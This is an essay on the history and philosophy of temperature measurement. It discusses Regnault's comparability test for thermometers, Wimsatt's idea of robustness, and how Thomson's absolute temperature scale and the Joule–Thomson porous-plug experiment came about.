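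Some of the closest agreements came from shared assumptions. For molten soft iron, Clément and Desormes got 3,988 °F with ice and 3,902 °F with water, about 2% apart. The modern value is between 2,700 and 2,900 °F. Both methods used the same specific heat for iron, so if iron takes more heat per degree when it is very hot, both would overstate its temperature by the same proportion. Guyton's figure for silver is within 20 °F of Daniell's second one, but Chaldecott points out that Guyton's is a clay reading with a new conversion. The same conversion puts cast iron at 8,696 °F.

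The figures for silver's melting point from 1827 to 1836 are better evidence. Prinsep, Daniell and Pouillet came within 43 °F of one another and within 110 °F of the modern value. Two of them measured the expansion of air and the third the lengthening of a platinum bar, so the agreement is between two largely independent methods rather than three. It weakens at higher temperatures. Daniell and Pouillet differ by 176 °F for gold and by at least 590 °F for cast iron, where both had extrapolated furthest.

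Chang's claim also omits reasons to prefer the rivals that do not depend on their agreement. Daniell calibrated his bar over a range of about 600 °F and extended the result to roughly three and a half times that range for gold, while Wedgwood extended his conversion to more than thirty times the range he had measured. Daniell's instrument also did better when its construction varied, a test that Wedgwood's clay had failed badly. Daniell measured melting gold with a platinum bar and with an iron one. Scaling each reading in proportion from boiling mercury gives about 2,070 °F for platinum and 2,110 °F for iron, a difference of 2%.

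### The freezing point of mercury

Mercury thermometers also fail in extreme cold. In Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s, the German naturalist Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany on Hudson Bay, stood a mercury thermometer in a cylinder of mercury. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read the thermometer while the mercury inside it was still liquid, and it showed −40 °F (−40 °C). According to Granados Mateo, Cavendish designed the experiment and had to assume that mercury contracts regularly down to its freezing point.

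Pouillet checked the figure for mercury's freezing point in 1837 without a mercury thermometer. He cooled his instruments with a paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, and compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a bismuth-copper junction that produces an electric current when its temperature changes. Their readings stayed proportional from the freezing point of water down to the temperature of the paste. The thermocouple then gave −40.5 °C for freezing mercury, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that.

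Chang, as quoted by NYU, calls this an "impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". It is stronger than anything the furnace workers had, because the methods used three different physical effects and Pouillet had to go only about 40 °C below the ordinary scale. Even so, his instruments, which agreed with one another to within half a degree, all read more than a degree below the modern value of −38.8 °C.

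## What agreement between thermometers does and does not show

Pouillet's figures for freezing mercury show that instruments can agree closely and all be wrong. Regnault's air thermometers agreed even more closely, but at temperatures where nobody could check them independently. How strongly their agreement supports their accuracy depends on what Regnault assumed in his test and which errors it could detect.

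### One property, one value

Regnault's case against mercury thermometers relies on the principle of single value, which Chang states as the claim that a real physical property can never have two different values in the same situation. Without this principle, a physicist could accept both 360.5° and 354° as the temperature of one bath, and no thermometer would fail Regnault's comparability test.

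A badly stirred bath has different temperatures in different places, but it is not an exception, because "situation" has to mean one place at one time. Readings of 50 °C and 122 °F also don't count as two values, because they are the same temperature in different units.

NYU reports that Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify the principle. "The bath is at 354°" and "the bath is at 360.5°" contradict each other only if we already assume that a bath cannot be at two temperatures. Experience does not help, because when readings conflict, people look for a fault in one of the thermometers and nobody concludes that the bath has two temperatures. Chang calls the principle ontological, meaning that people will not accept anything that violates it as part of reality. He allows that such principles may be false, but thinks people should try to improve them rather than stop stating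 them. He compares them with the senses, which also come with no guarantee.

An operationalist can accept the principle and still reject Regnault's conclusion. If crystal-mercury-temperature and ordinary-glass-mercury-temperature are two properties, each can have a single value in the bath, and the different readings do not conflict. So Regnault also had to assume that both thermometers measure the same property. This is a reasonable assumption for two mercury thermometers, since otherwise each type of glass would need its own quantity. It is harder to accept for Wedgwood's clay, because the clay's shrinkage depends on time as well as heat.

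### De Luc's assumptions and Regnault's

Chang describes both men's tests as overdetermination. An experimenter relies on a set of assumptions to find the same quantity in more than one way. Agreement between the results counts in favour of the assumptions, and disagreement counts against them. Ordinary hypothesis testing is a special case, in which the scientist deduces the quantity's value from the hypothesis and then observes it.

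De Luc calculated 40 degrees but his mercury thermometer read 38.6, so at least one of his three assumptions was wrong: that mercury expands uniformly, that no heat was lost, or that the specific heat of water is constant.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but from that hypothesis together with many others that he takes for granted. If the prediction fails, he learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

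One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory, together with Newton's assumptions about the forces that act on the projectiles, implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem agreed that this refuted the system as a whole, but he thought that physicists who cared enough about the projectiles could have kept them and changed the assumptions about forces. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

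The dispute over De Luc's mixtures fits Duhem's argument. De Luc kept the assumption that specific heat is constant and concluded that mercury was slightly inaccurate. Haüy kept the assumption that mercury was accurate and gave up constant specific heat, and Dalton gave up both. All three positions are consistent with the reading of 38.6. Even a perfect match between calculation and reading would not have settled the matter because, as Crawford knew, two errors can cancel.

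Chang calls Regnault's method minimalist overdetermination, because Regnault relied on as few untestable assumptions as he could. He determined each temperature twice, both times by reading a thermometer. He assumed that two bulbs in one well-stirred bath have the same temperature, but he needed no theory of what heat is or how much of it water absorbs. If the readings disagree, few explanations remain besides the type of thermometer.

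Regnault still needed some theory. Duhem also held that a physicist cannot adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without it. Regnault used the laws of fluids to turn the heights of mercury columns into pressures, and he corrected for the expansion of the glass and for the air in the connecting tube. Even the assumption that two bulbs in a bath come to the same temperature is a claim about heat. Chang says only that Regnault needed no *significant* additional hypotheses about heat and temperature, which seems right.

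Regnault's remaining assumptions are also easier to check separately than De Luc's. An experimenter can swap the two bulbs to see whether one side of the bath is hotter, or put them back in melting ice to see whether their readings there have shifted. De Luc could not separately check his assumption that the specific heat of water is constant, because measuring specific heat requires a thermometer that is already trusted.

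### Comparable types that disagree, and types that all fail

Chang thinks that removing assumptions makes a test's verdict more trustworthy but does not guarantee that the test will give one. NYU describes two situations in which the test would give no verdict.

Several types of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test of comparability and still disagree with one another. Suppose that makers had settled on ordinary glass and learned to reproduce it perfectly. All mercury thermometers would then have agreed with one another, and so would all air thermometers, but the two types would have been 4° apart when the air thermometers read 350°. By the principle of single value, at least one type would be wrong, and comparability could not show which. A physicist would have to choose for some other reason, such as convenience or a theory of expansion.

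Regnault escaped this difficulty mainly because air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers gave nearly the same readings. In his 1848 paper on an absolute scale, Thomson called this close agreement remarkable and thought it greatly increased the practical value of the air thermometer. But comparability does not imply that thermometers filled with different gases will agree. Regnault tested this in a separate set of experiments, and the sulphur dioxide thermometer disagreed with the others.

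In the other situation, no type of thermometer meets the comparability criterion. This nearly happened, because if Regnault had not calibrated each air thermometer separately, those filled with his thinnest and densest air would have disagreed almost as badly as mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass.

Strictly speaking, even the air thermometers failed, since their largest disagreement was slightly more than Regnault's experimental error. He called the air thermometer "perfectly comparable" because air thermometers disagreed with each other so much less than mercury ones did. In effect, his test ranked the types. A type that passes with one set of instruments may also fail with more precise ones. Air thermometers probably would, since the way air expands depends slightly on its density.

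An instrument can also pass Regnault's test because it is crude. Copies of a thermometer that read 0 until water boiled and 100 from then on would all agree with one another and be correct at both fixed points, but nobody could use them to tell a cool bath from a hot one. Comparability is therefore valuable only in an instrument that can also detect small differences in temperature. Regnault's air thermometers could, since a change of one degree altered the pressure in the bulb by nearly 3 mm of mercury.

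### Relabelling the air scale

Suppose now that air thermometers agreed perfectly, whatever the density of the air in them. Their agreement still would not show that their degrees mark equal steps of temperature. To see this, let a maker replace every air reading *t* with a new number:

*t*′ = *t* + 0.0005 × *t* × (*t* − 100).

The added term is zero at 0° and at 100°, so melting ice and boiling water keep their numbers. Other temperatures do not.

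| Air reading | New number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 48.75 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 210 |
| 300 | 330 |
| 340 | 380.8 |

At the top of Regnault's density test, the two air thermometers read 339.68° and 339.39°. On the new scale they read 380.39° and 380.01°, so their difference grows from 0.29° to 0.37°. The mercury thermometers that read 360.5° and 354° now read 407.5° and 399.0°. Their difference grows from 6.5° to 8.5°, which is still more than twenty times the difference between the air thermometers. Repeating all of Regnault's comparisons on the new scale would lead to the same conclusions.

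The same is true of any rule that leaves 0 and 100 in place and always turns a higher old reading into a higher new one. Under such a rule, two thermometers agree after the change if and only if they agreed before it. The formula used here multiplies small differences near a temperature *t* by its slope, 0.95 + 0.001*t*, which is about 1.29 at 340°. However many thermometers a physicist compares, and of whatever type, he will find no reason to favour one of these scales over another, as long as he applies the same rule to all of them.

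The new scale does change the intervals. The steps from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 300 are equal on the air scale, but they are 110 and 120 on the new scale. Comparability can show that two baths are equally hot, or that one is hotter than the other, which is enough for an ordinal scale. An interval scale also requires evidence about whether one temperature difference equals another, which comparability does not provide.

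Although nobody would choose this formula, Dalton seriously proposed scales of the same kind. His cube-root rule of 1802 and his constant-ratio rule of 1808 both relabel the gas scale without changing the fixed points. Regnault's comparisons fit Dalton's rules as well as they fit a straight line. The straight line is easier to calculate with, which is reason enough for a conventionalist to choose it, but for a realist it remains an open question whether a bath at 200° really lies halfway between baths at 100° and 300°.

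Relabelling also shows that the size of a disagreement in degrees means little by itself. If degrees above 100° were twenty times as large, the mercury thermometers' disagreement would fall from 6.5° to about 0.3°, but the air thermometers' would also fall, from 0.29° to about 0.015°. The disagreement of one type has to be compared with that of another in the same surroundings.

### Errors that every instrument shares

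Regnault's density test compared thermometers of the same type. It was a good test of whether the amount of air in the bulb affects the reading, but it could not detect an error common to both thermometers, such as a wrong allowance for the kind of glass used in both or a wrong law for the expansion of air.

Agreement between types is stronger evidence, because hydrogen and carbon dioxide need not share the peculiarities of air. But the gas thermometers all held gas at constant volume in a glass bulb, balanced its pressure against mercury, used the same two fixed points and turned pressure into degrees by the same straight-line formula. Their agreement can also be explained without the formula. Different thin gases behave alike because their molecules hardly attract one another, and they would do so even if their pressure did not rise in a straight line with temperature.

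The philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. To show why independence matters, he supposes that each step in an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs five such steps is sound only 59% of the time, whereas three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 10% chance of failure, all fail only 0.1% of the time.

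The second figure holds only if the arguments are independent. If half of each argument's 10% chance of failure comes from one assumption that all three share, they fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as independent arguments would. Adding more arguments that use the same assumption cannot bring that rate below 5%. Clément and Desormes had this problem when they estimated the temperature of molten iron, because their ice and water methods both relied on the same specific heat.

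Wimsatt calls this illusory robustness. His main example is group selection, which is natural selection between whole groups of organisms rather than between the individuals in them. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overcome opposing individual selection.

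Wade reviewed the models and found five simplifying assumptions that many of them shared. All five were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three, and five models used all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how quickly they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Laboratory experiments on beetles don't establish how often group selection matters in the wild, but after Wade's review the models' agreement was no longer much evidence that it is rare.

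Wimsatt also thinks that disagreement can be useful. If two instruments detect the same thing and give different readings, the difference must come from the instruments, and studying it teaches the experimenter about them. For example, if a physicist assumes that the bath has one temperature, the gap between the readings of Regnault's crystal and ordinary-glass mercury thermometers measures how differently the two glasses expand.

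Insisting on agreement can also mean discarding something real. Wimsatt describes how image processors combined many pictures of Mars so that random noise would average out. The planet's moon Deimos disappeared too, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew that Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program until it found it.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

Many readers take Chang to be a coherentist about measurement. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, whereas foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from any others. The history of thermometers suits coherentism, because physicists never had a reading they could trust without already trusting something else. For a coherentist, the agreement between thermometers itself justifies physicists in believing the readings.

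That is probably stronger than what Chang means. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* attributes to him the view that coherentism works better as an account of progress than of justification. On that view, a physicist may reasonably start from a coherent scale and try to improve it, without claiming that its coherence proves it right. This position is more defensible because coherence is easy to achieve. The models of group selection agreed with one another, and every relabelled air scale is as coherent as the original.

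A realist can value agreement for another reason, as evidence that the instruments respond to a single quantity. A hot bath feels hot, lengthens a column of mercury, raises the pressure of air in a bulb and melts wax. If one property of the bath causes all of these effects, instruments that use different effects should rank baths in the same order, and it should be possible to convert one instrument's readings into another's. If unrelated properties caused them, this agreement would be a coincidence. On this view, "temperature" names whatever the common cause turns out to be. This explains better than coherentism why the instruments have to be different, since ten copies of one thermometer would agree even if they were all responding to some quirk of the design.

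How confident agreement should make a physicist depends on how likely the instruments were to agree without a common cause, and on how plausible a common cause was beforehand. Suppose instruments would agree nine times out of ten if they had a common cause, and one time in twenty by chance. Agreement then multiplies the odds of a common cause by 18. A physicist who began at even odds should become about 95% confident. One who thought only one in a hundred proposed quantities is real should become about 15% confident. Temperature was plausible from the start, because people could already feel that some things are hotter than others.

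The choice of instruments matters as well. Harris (2025) writes in *Robustness Reexamined* that philosophers who use probability to analyse arguments from agreement have usually defined the diversity of methods as some kind of statistical independence. In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed that a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. By this standard, Regnault's change of density was a good choice because it ruled out the possibility that air thermometers agreed only because they contained equal amounts of air. His change of gas ruled out an explanation based on something peculiar to air. Neither change tested whether pressure rises in a straight line with temperature.

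Even very different instruments can agree without measuring the same thing, if the properties they measure vary together over the range examined. Between 0° and 100°, the heat in a pound of water rises steadily with its temperature. An experimenter who worked only with liquid water could measure heat with a calorimeter and temperature with a thermometer, and the two instruments would always put his samples in the same order. He might well conclude that heat and temperature are the same quantity. Melting ice would show him that they are not, because it absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays constant. Testing over a wider range and in more unusual conditions is the best protection against this mistake, but Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340°.

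Even if thermometers agree because they respond to a common cause, that does not determine the size of a degree. If temperature causes mercury to expand and air to press harder, then so does any quantity we get by renumbering temperatures in the same order. A physicist can prefer the numbering that gives the simplest laws, but a conventionalist chooses a scale in the same way. In 1848 Thomson accepted that Regnault had given physicists a strict way to construct a scale, but he still described the air scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He objected that it depended on one particular substance, and he thought the theory of heat engines offered a way to define temperature without that dependence.

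## Thomson's absolute temperature and the Joule–Thomson correction

Thomson had worked in Regnault's laboratory in Paris in 1845. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he wrote that physicists already had as good a practical solution to the problem of measuring temperature as they could want. But a strict definition of the air scale has to specify one gas at one pressure, and there is no reason in the nature of temperature to choose air at 760 mm over hydrogen at 500 mm.

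A scale of equal additions of heat would not help, because specific heats vary, so the scale would depend on the body heated. Thomson needed an effect of temperature that is the same for every substance, and found one in the theory of heat engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had published in 1824. He had not yet seen Carnot's book and knew the theory from an 1834 paper by Émile Clapeyron.

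### Carnot's engine

A steam engine takes in heat at a hot boiler, gives out heat at a cold condenser and does work in between. Carnot reduced this to an ideal cycle of four strokes. *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (Thomson, 1849) describes the cycle for a cylinder that contains a little water under a piston. Heat can pass only through the cylinder's base. The apparatus also includes two large bodies, one hot and one cold, each at a constant temperature, and a stand that lets no heat through.

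1. The cylinder stands on the hot body. Water evaporates, and the steam pushes the piston up. The contents stay at the hot temperature and take in heat.
2. The cylinder stands on the insulating stand. The steam keeps pushing the piston up, but no heat enters, so the contents cool until they reach the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder stands on the cold body. Someone pushes the piston down, steam condenses, and the contents give out heat at the cold temperature.
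4. The cylinder stands on the insulating stand again. Someone pushes the piston down to where it started, and the contents warm up to the hot temperature.

The water and steam end in the same state as they began. The steam was hotter and at higher pressure while the piston rose than while it fell, so the engine has done more work than it has used.

The cycle is also reversible. Heat passes only between bodies at the same temperature, and there is no friction, so an operator can run every stroke backwards. Doing so uses the work that the engine produced and moves the same heat back from the cold body to the hot one.

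Carnot used this to prove that no engine can do better. If another engine got more work out of the same heat between the same two bodies, it could drive a reversible engine backwards to put all the heat back and still have work left over. The pair would produce work from nothing. All reversible engines must therefore get the same work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, whether they contain steam, air or anything else.

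Thomson called the work per unit of heat per degree, for a very small difference in temperature, "Carnot's coefficient", and later Carnot's function, μ. μ should depend only on the temperature. He tested this by comparing values that Carnot and Clapeyron had calculated from older experiments with his own, calculated from Regnault's measurements on steam. The figures are in foot-pounds, and the unit of heat is the amount that warms a pound of water from 0° to 1° centigrade.

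| Substance | Temperature, °C | μ from older experiments | μ from Regnault's steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.5 | 4.38 | 4.96 |
| Ether | 35.5 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Alcohol | 78.8 | 3.96 | 4.03 |
| Water | 100 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Turpentine | 156.8 | 3.53 | 3.45 |

The other three liquids agree with Regnault's figures for steam to within about 2%, closer than the older figure for water itself. Air differs by 12%, which Thomson blamed on poor data. The comparison is fair support for Carnot's theory, though not a precise test.

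### The scale of 1848

Thomson defined a degree by the work that heat does in falling through it. On his scale, a unit of heat that passes from a body at *T*° to a body at (*T* − 1)° through a perfect engine gives the same work "whatever be the number *T*". Carnot had compared heat in an engine to water on a water wheel. In that comparison, Thomson's degree is like a metre of height, because a litre of water does the same work in falling a metre from any height. The scale is "absolute" in that it does not depend on any one substance, but it is not counted from absolute zero.

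To compare the new scale with the air scale, Thomson needed the work that a perfect steam engine produces for each degree on an air thermometer. Consider a moment in stroke 2 and a moment in stroke 4 when the pressure *p* is the same. In stroke 2 the cylinder holds more heat, by the amount *H* that it took from the hot body, and the extra heat is there as extra steam. If *k* is the heat needed to make a unit volume of steam, the extra steam fills a volume *H*/*k*. It came from a volume σ*H*/*k* of water, where σ is the density of steam divided by that of water. The volume under the piston is therefore greater in stroke 2 by (1 − σ)*H*/*k*. Adding up this difference over all the pressures in the cycle gives the work:

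*W* = *H* × ∫ [(1 − σ)/*k*] × (d*p*/d*t*) d*t*,

where *t* is the air-thermometer temperature and the integral runs from the cold body to the hot one. The expression multiplying d*t* is Carnot's function, μ.

In Regnault's data, for example, the pressure of steam near 100° rises by about 76 pounds per square foot for each degree, and a cubic foot of steam takes about 19.8 units of heat to form. Dividing 76 by 19.8 gives 3.84 foot-pounds of work per unit of heat for each degree. Near 0° the same calculation gives 4.96. A unit of heat therefore does more work in falling through one air-thermometer degree near freezing than near boiling, so an air-thermometer degree near freezing must span more of Thomson's scale.

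Thomson's 1849 paper tabulates the total work from 0° up to each air-thermometer temperature. The total at 100° is 435.695 foot-pounds. Dividing each total by this figure and multiplying by 100 gives the temperature on the 1848 scale.

| Air thermometer | Work from 0°, foot-pounds | 1848 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 120.014 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 232.185 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 337.084 | 77.4 |
| 100 | 435.695 | 100 |
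| 150 | 618.142 | 141.9 |
| 200 | 786.175 | 180.4 |
| 230 | 881.870 | 202.4 |

The air thermometer and the 1848 scale differ by 3.3° halfway between the fixed points and by almost 20° at 200°, far more than Regnault's mercury thermometers differed from one another. The gap also grows without limit in the cold. Thomson noted that the air scale puts "infinite cold" only 273° below freezing, where the air's volume would shrink to nothing. No finite number of degrees on his own scale reaches that point.

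To calculate these figures, Thomson assumed that the pressure of steam in contact with water depends only on temperature, which Regnault's measurements supported. Regnault had measured the heat needed to make a given *weight* of steam, but *k* is the heat for a given *volume*, so Thomson also needed the density of steam. Nobody had measured it accurately above 100°, so he calculated it from Boyle's law and the law of equal expansion, and warned that the result "may be very erroneous" near 230°. He also assumed, with Carnot, that all the heat an engine takes in comes out at the cold end.

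### Joule's objection and the definition of 1854

James Joule, an experimenter in Manchester, denied that last assumption. He had generated heat by stirring liquids and by moving conductors near magnets, and he argued that an engine must turn some of its heat into work. Thomson knew of this in 1848 but thought the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible, certainly undiscovered".

By 1849 Thomson was less comfortable with Carnot's theory. Heat conducted along an iron bar from a hot body to a cold one does no work, although an engine could have used it to do some. According to Carnot's theory, that work was lost. Thomson wrote that "nothing can be lost in the operations of nature", and he admitted that he had no answer to the problem. But he thought that giving up Carnot's assumption would mean rebuilding the theory of heat from its foundation.

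William Rankine and Rudolf Clausius did so within two years. As Thomson acknowledged in his own new theory, they reasoned much as Carnot had but from the opposite axiom. If an engine takes in heat *Q*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂, the work is

*W* = *J* × (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂),

where *J* is the mechanical equivalent of heat. Joule had found that it takes 1,390 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by one degree centigrade.

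Carnot's conclusion that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures still held, but with a new proof. If a more efficient engine existed, it could drive the reversible engine backwards so that the hot body lost no heat overall. Together the two engines would then take heat from the cold body alone and turn it all into work, which Thomson held to be impossible.

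The 1848 definition was harder to keep, because in the later theory a unit of heat does not fall unchanged from one temperature to another. Some of it is converted into work at each degree. If a whole unit of heat passed through every degree from 100° to 0°, the work would add up to 436 foot-pounds. With the later theory and figures, a perfect engine gets only about 372 from a unit that enters at 100°, because less heat remains at each step. Thomson could have repaired the definition by referring only to the heat that enters each degree, but he chose a different scale.

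In a letter of 1848, Joule suggested that Carnot's function, μ, is the constant *J* divided by the temperature counted from the zero of the air thermometer, about 273° below freezing. In *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion.--Part II* (1854), Joule and Thomson found this very nearly true and made it exact by defining absolute temperature as *T* = *J*/μ.

The definition in terms of heat follows in a few steps. An engine that takes in heat *Q* at *T* and works across a tiny interval d*T* produces work

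d*W* = *Q* × μ × d*T* = *J* × *Q* × d*T*/*T*.

But the work is also *J* times the heat that disappears, d*Q*. So d*Q*/*Q* = d*T*/*T*, and the heat shrinks in the same proportion as the temperature. Now let a chain of such engines run from *T*₁ down to *T*₂, each one taking in the heat that the one above gives out. Over the whole chain,

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

On Thomson's absolute scale, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat a reversible engine takes in at the higher one to the heat it gives out at the lower. Joule and Thomson put boiling water at about 373.7 and melting ice at about 273.7, so an engine working between them can turn at most 100/373.7 of its heat into work, or 27%.

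Ratios of absolute temperatures have a physical meaning, unlike ratios of Celsius temperatures. A body at 600 degrees absolute is twice as hot as one at 300, in the sense that a perfect engine running between them passes to the colder body half the heat it takes from the hotter one. The size of the degree is still a matter of convention. Joule and Thomson kept 100 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water to stay consistent with existing thermometers, although they thought it better in principle to assign a number to one fixed point and expected physicists to do so eventually.

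On Thomson's 1848 scale, each degree corresponds to the same amount of work per unit of heat. That work is proportional to d*T*/*T*, where *T* is the temperature on his 1854 scale, so the 1848 temperature is a logarithmic function of *T*. If a gas follows the simple law exactly, its volume grows by a constant ratio for each degree on the 1848 scale. Dalton had adopted a scale with this property in 1808, for quite different reasons.

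Thomson had wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and he now had two. Joule and Thomson acknowledged that Carnot's function "or any arbitrary function of Carnot's function" could serve as temperature, so independence from particular substances does not settle which intervals are equal. They preferred the 1854 scale because it nearly matches the air scale and gives simpler equations, both reasons a conventionalist would recognise. But it is not a matter of convention that Carnot's function, μ, has the same value for every substance at a given temperature. Anyone who adopts either definition therefore gets the same numbers from steam as from air.

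### A definition that no engine can carry out

In principle, a physicist could now find the temperature of a furnace by running a perfect engine between it and melting ice and measuring the heat exchanged at each end. Real engines leak heat and have friction, so they turn less heat into work. If an engine running between boiling water and melting ice turned 10% of its heat into work and was mistaken for a perfect one, the ratio *Q*₂/*Q*₁ would be 0.9, and the calculated temperature of melting ice would be 900 degrees above absolute zero.

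Chang describes the difficulty as one of abstraction. According to NYU's notes on his fourth chapter, an abstract description leaves out some of a thing's properties. For example, a geometrical triangle has a shape but no colour or material. Idealization instead adds something that no real thing has, such as perfectly straight sides. Absolute temperature is defined by the Carnot cycle, which is abstract because it leaves out what the engine is made of.

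Operationalization connects such a quantity to physical procedures that give it values. Chang divides it into two steps. In imaging, the physicist imagines a concrete system that would fit the abstract description, such as a frictionless cylinder of steam and water between two endless reservoirs of heat. In matching, the physicist looks for real apparatus that behaves like the image. Chang judges an operationalization by how well the imagined and real systems correspond, because there are no known true values to check the readings against.

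In 1848 Thomson used only the properties of steam, so he did not have to build an engine. The same volume of steam appears in Carnot's cylinder and in Regnault's boiler, where Regnault had made measurements.

Chang also thinks that an abstract concept without operations corresponds to nothing definite in the physical world. This seems too strong. No engine can beat a reversible one, so even a poor engine sets a limit on absolute temperature. An engine working between boiling water and melting ice that turned 10% of its heat into work would prove that melting ice lies no more than 900 degrees above zero. The definition therefore ruled out some values before anyone could measure absolute temperature well.

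According to a 1904 textbook that NYU quotes, any thermodynamic equation that links absolute temperature to pressure and volume can be used to estimate that temperature. Chang replies that pressure and volume in these equations are abstract too, and that a mercury pressure gauge is no easier to justify than a mercury thermometer. He is right that pressure also needs a measurement procedure, but providing one is less difficult than it is for temperature. A column of mercury shows pressure by its weight, and temperature enters only as a small correction to the mercury's density.

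Joule and Thomson saw a more serious problem. Even if a physicist knew the pressure of a gas at every volume and every reading of some ordinary thermometer, he would still know nothing about its absolute temperature, because a different numbering of the thermometer would fit the same data. Regnault's comparisons had left the same freedom to relabel the scale. To remove it, the physicist needs a measurement that involves heat, such as a specific heat or the cooling of a gas that escapes through a narrow opening.

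### Mayer's hypothesis

For their second image, Joule and Thomson used a gas instead of an engine. They showed that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature if a claim about heat and work held.

In 1842 the German physician Julius Robert Mayer assumed that when air expands at constant temperature, all the heat it absorbs goes into the work it does on its surroundings, and none into changing the air itself. He used this to calculate the mechanical equivalent of heat, *J*. If *W* is the work and *Q* the heat, the hypothesis is *W* = *JQ*.

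Let *t* now be the temperature on a gas thermometer, counted from the gas's own zero, so that *pv* = *ct* for some constant *c*. NYU's notes give the following argument.

1. When the gas expands from volume *v*₀ to *v*₁ at temperature *t*, it does the work *W* = *ct* × log(*v*₁/*v*₀), where log is the natural logarithm.
2. At a temperature lower by d*t*, the same expansion does less work, by *c* × log(*v*₁/*v*₀) × d*t*, which equals (*W*/*t*) × d*t*. This is what a small Carnot cycle between the two temperatures gains.
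3. By the definition of Carnot's function, the gain is also *Q* × μ × d*t*. So μ = *W*/(*Qt*).
4. If Mayer is right and *W* = *JQ*, then μ = *J*/*t*. But absolute temperature is *J*/μ, so it equals *t*.

The third step holds for any gas that obeys *pv* = *ct*. Only Mayer's hypothesis links the gas's temperature to the absolute one.

Joule and Thomson saw no reason to accept the hypothesis for air without testing it. They pointed out that water colder than 39.1 °F absorbs heat when compressed, even though compression takes work, so one cannot assume that the heat a fluid gives off under compression equals the work done on it.

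Joule had already tried a test in 1844, letting compressed air rush from one copper vessel into an empty one, both under water. He saw no change in the water's temperature. The air had done no work on anything outside, so it seemed to need no heat to expand. Ten years later he and Thomson calculated how large an effect he might have missed. The vessel had held 0.13 pounds of air, surrounded by 16½ pounds of water and 35 pounds of metal. If the air alone had cooled by 2.8°, the water and metal would have cooled by only 0.003°, about 900 times less, which he could not have detected.

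### The porous plug

In the new experiment, Joule and Thomson put a thermometer in the air itself. A pump drove air through a long copper coil in a water bath, which brought the air to the bath's temperature. The air then passed through a plug of cotton wool or silk in a boxwood nozzle. Boxwood conducts heat poorly, so little heat could enter from outside. The pressure was high before the plug and close to atmospheric after it. One thermometer stood in the bath and another in the stream of air leaving the plug.

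The air does work as it expands inside the plug, and friction turns that work back into heat. If the air obeys Boyle's law and Mayer's hypothesis, this heat exactly equals the heat the expansion absorbs, and the air comes out at the temperature of the bath. If the expansion absorbs more heat than the work supplies, the air comes out colder.

The effect is small and easily disturbed. After a change in pressure, the temperature of the air leaving the plug fluctuated for up to half an hour, partly because the nearby wood and metal had warmed or cooled. Joule and Thomson therefore ran the pump steadily for an hour and a half or two hours before taking readings. Their means for four of the plugs are as follows.

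| Plug | Fall in pressure, pounds per square inch | Cooling, °C | Cooling per pound, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton wool, 191 grains | 6.3 | 0.108 | 0.0170 |
| Cotton wool, 382 grains | 21.4 | 0.354 | 0.0165 |
| Silk handkerchief, 580 grains | 39.9 | 0.707 | 0.0177 |
| Silk waste, 740 grains | 64.5 | 1.110 | 0.0172 |

The air always cooled as it passed through the plug, in proportion to the fall in pressure, by about 0.26° per atmosphere. This proportion hardly changed whether the plug was cotton or silk, loose or tight, so the cooling came from the air and not from the plug.

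Carbon dioxide, which they drew from a brewer's fermenting vat, cooled about four and a half times as much as air. The effect weakened at higher temperatures. For a pressure drop of 100 pounds per square inch, carbon dioxide cooled by 8.33° when the bath was at about 13°, but by only 4.78° when it was at 91.5°. Hydrogen seemed to cool by about a thirteenth as much as air. Joule and Thomson distrusted this figure, which came from a small apparatus, but thought they had established a slight cooling. Hydrogen actually warms slightly at ordinary temperatures, so they were right that the effect is very small but wrong about its sign.

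Part of the cooling occurs because air and carbon dioxide depart slightly from Boyle's law, so the gas does a little more work in pushing its way out than was done in pushing it in. This part is unrelated to Mayer's hypothesis. After allowing for it, Joule and Thomson found that air compressed slightly at about 60 °F gives out 1 part in 417 more heat than the work accounts for. For carbon dioxide the excess was 1 part in 77.

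Mayer's hypothesis is therefore false, but the error for air is only about a quarter of one per cent. The excess also shrinks as the gas becomes less dense. This fits the idea that an expanding gas uses a little heat to pull its molecules apart, and uses less when they are already far apart.

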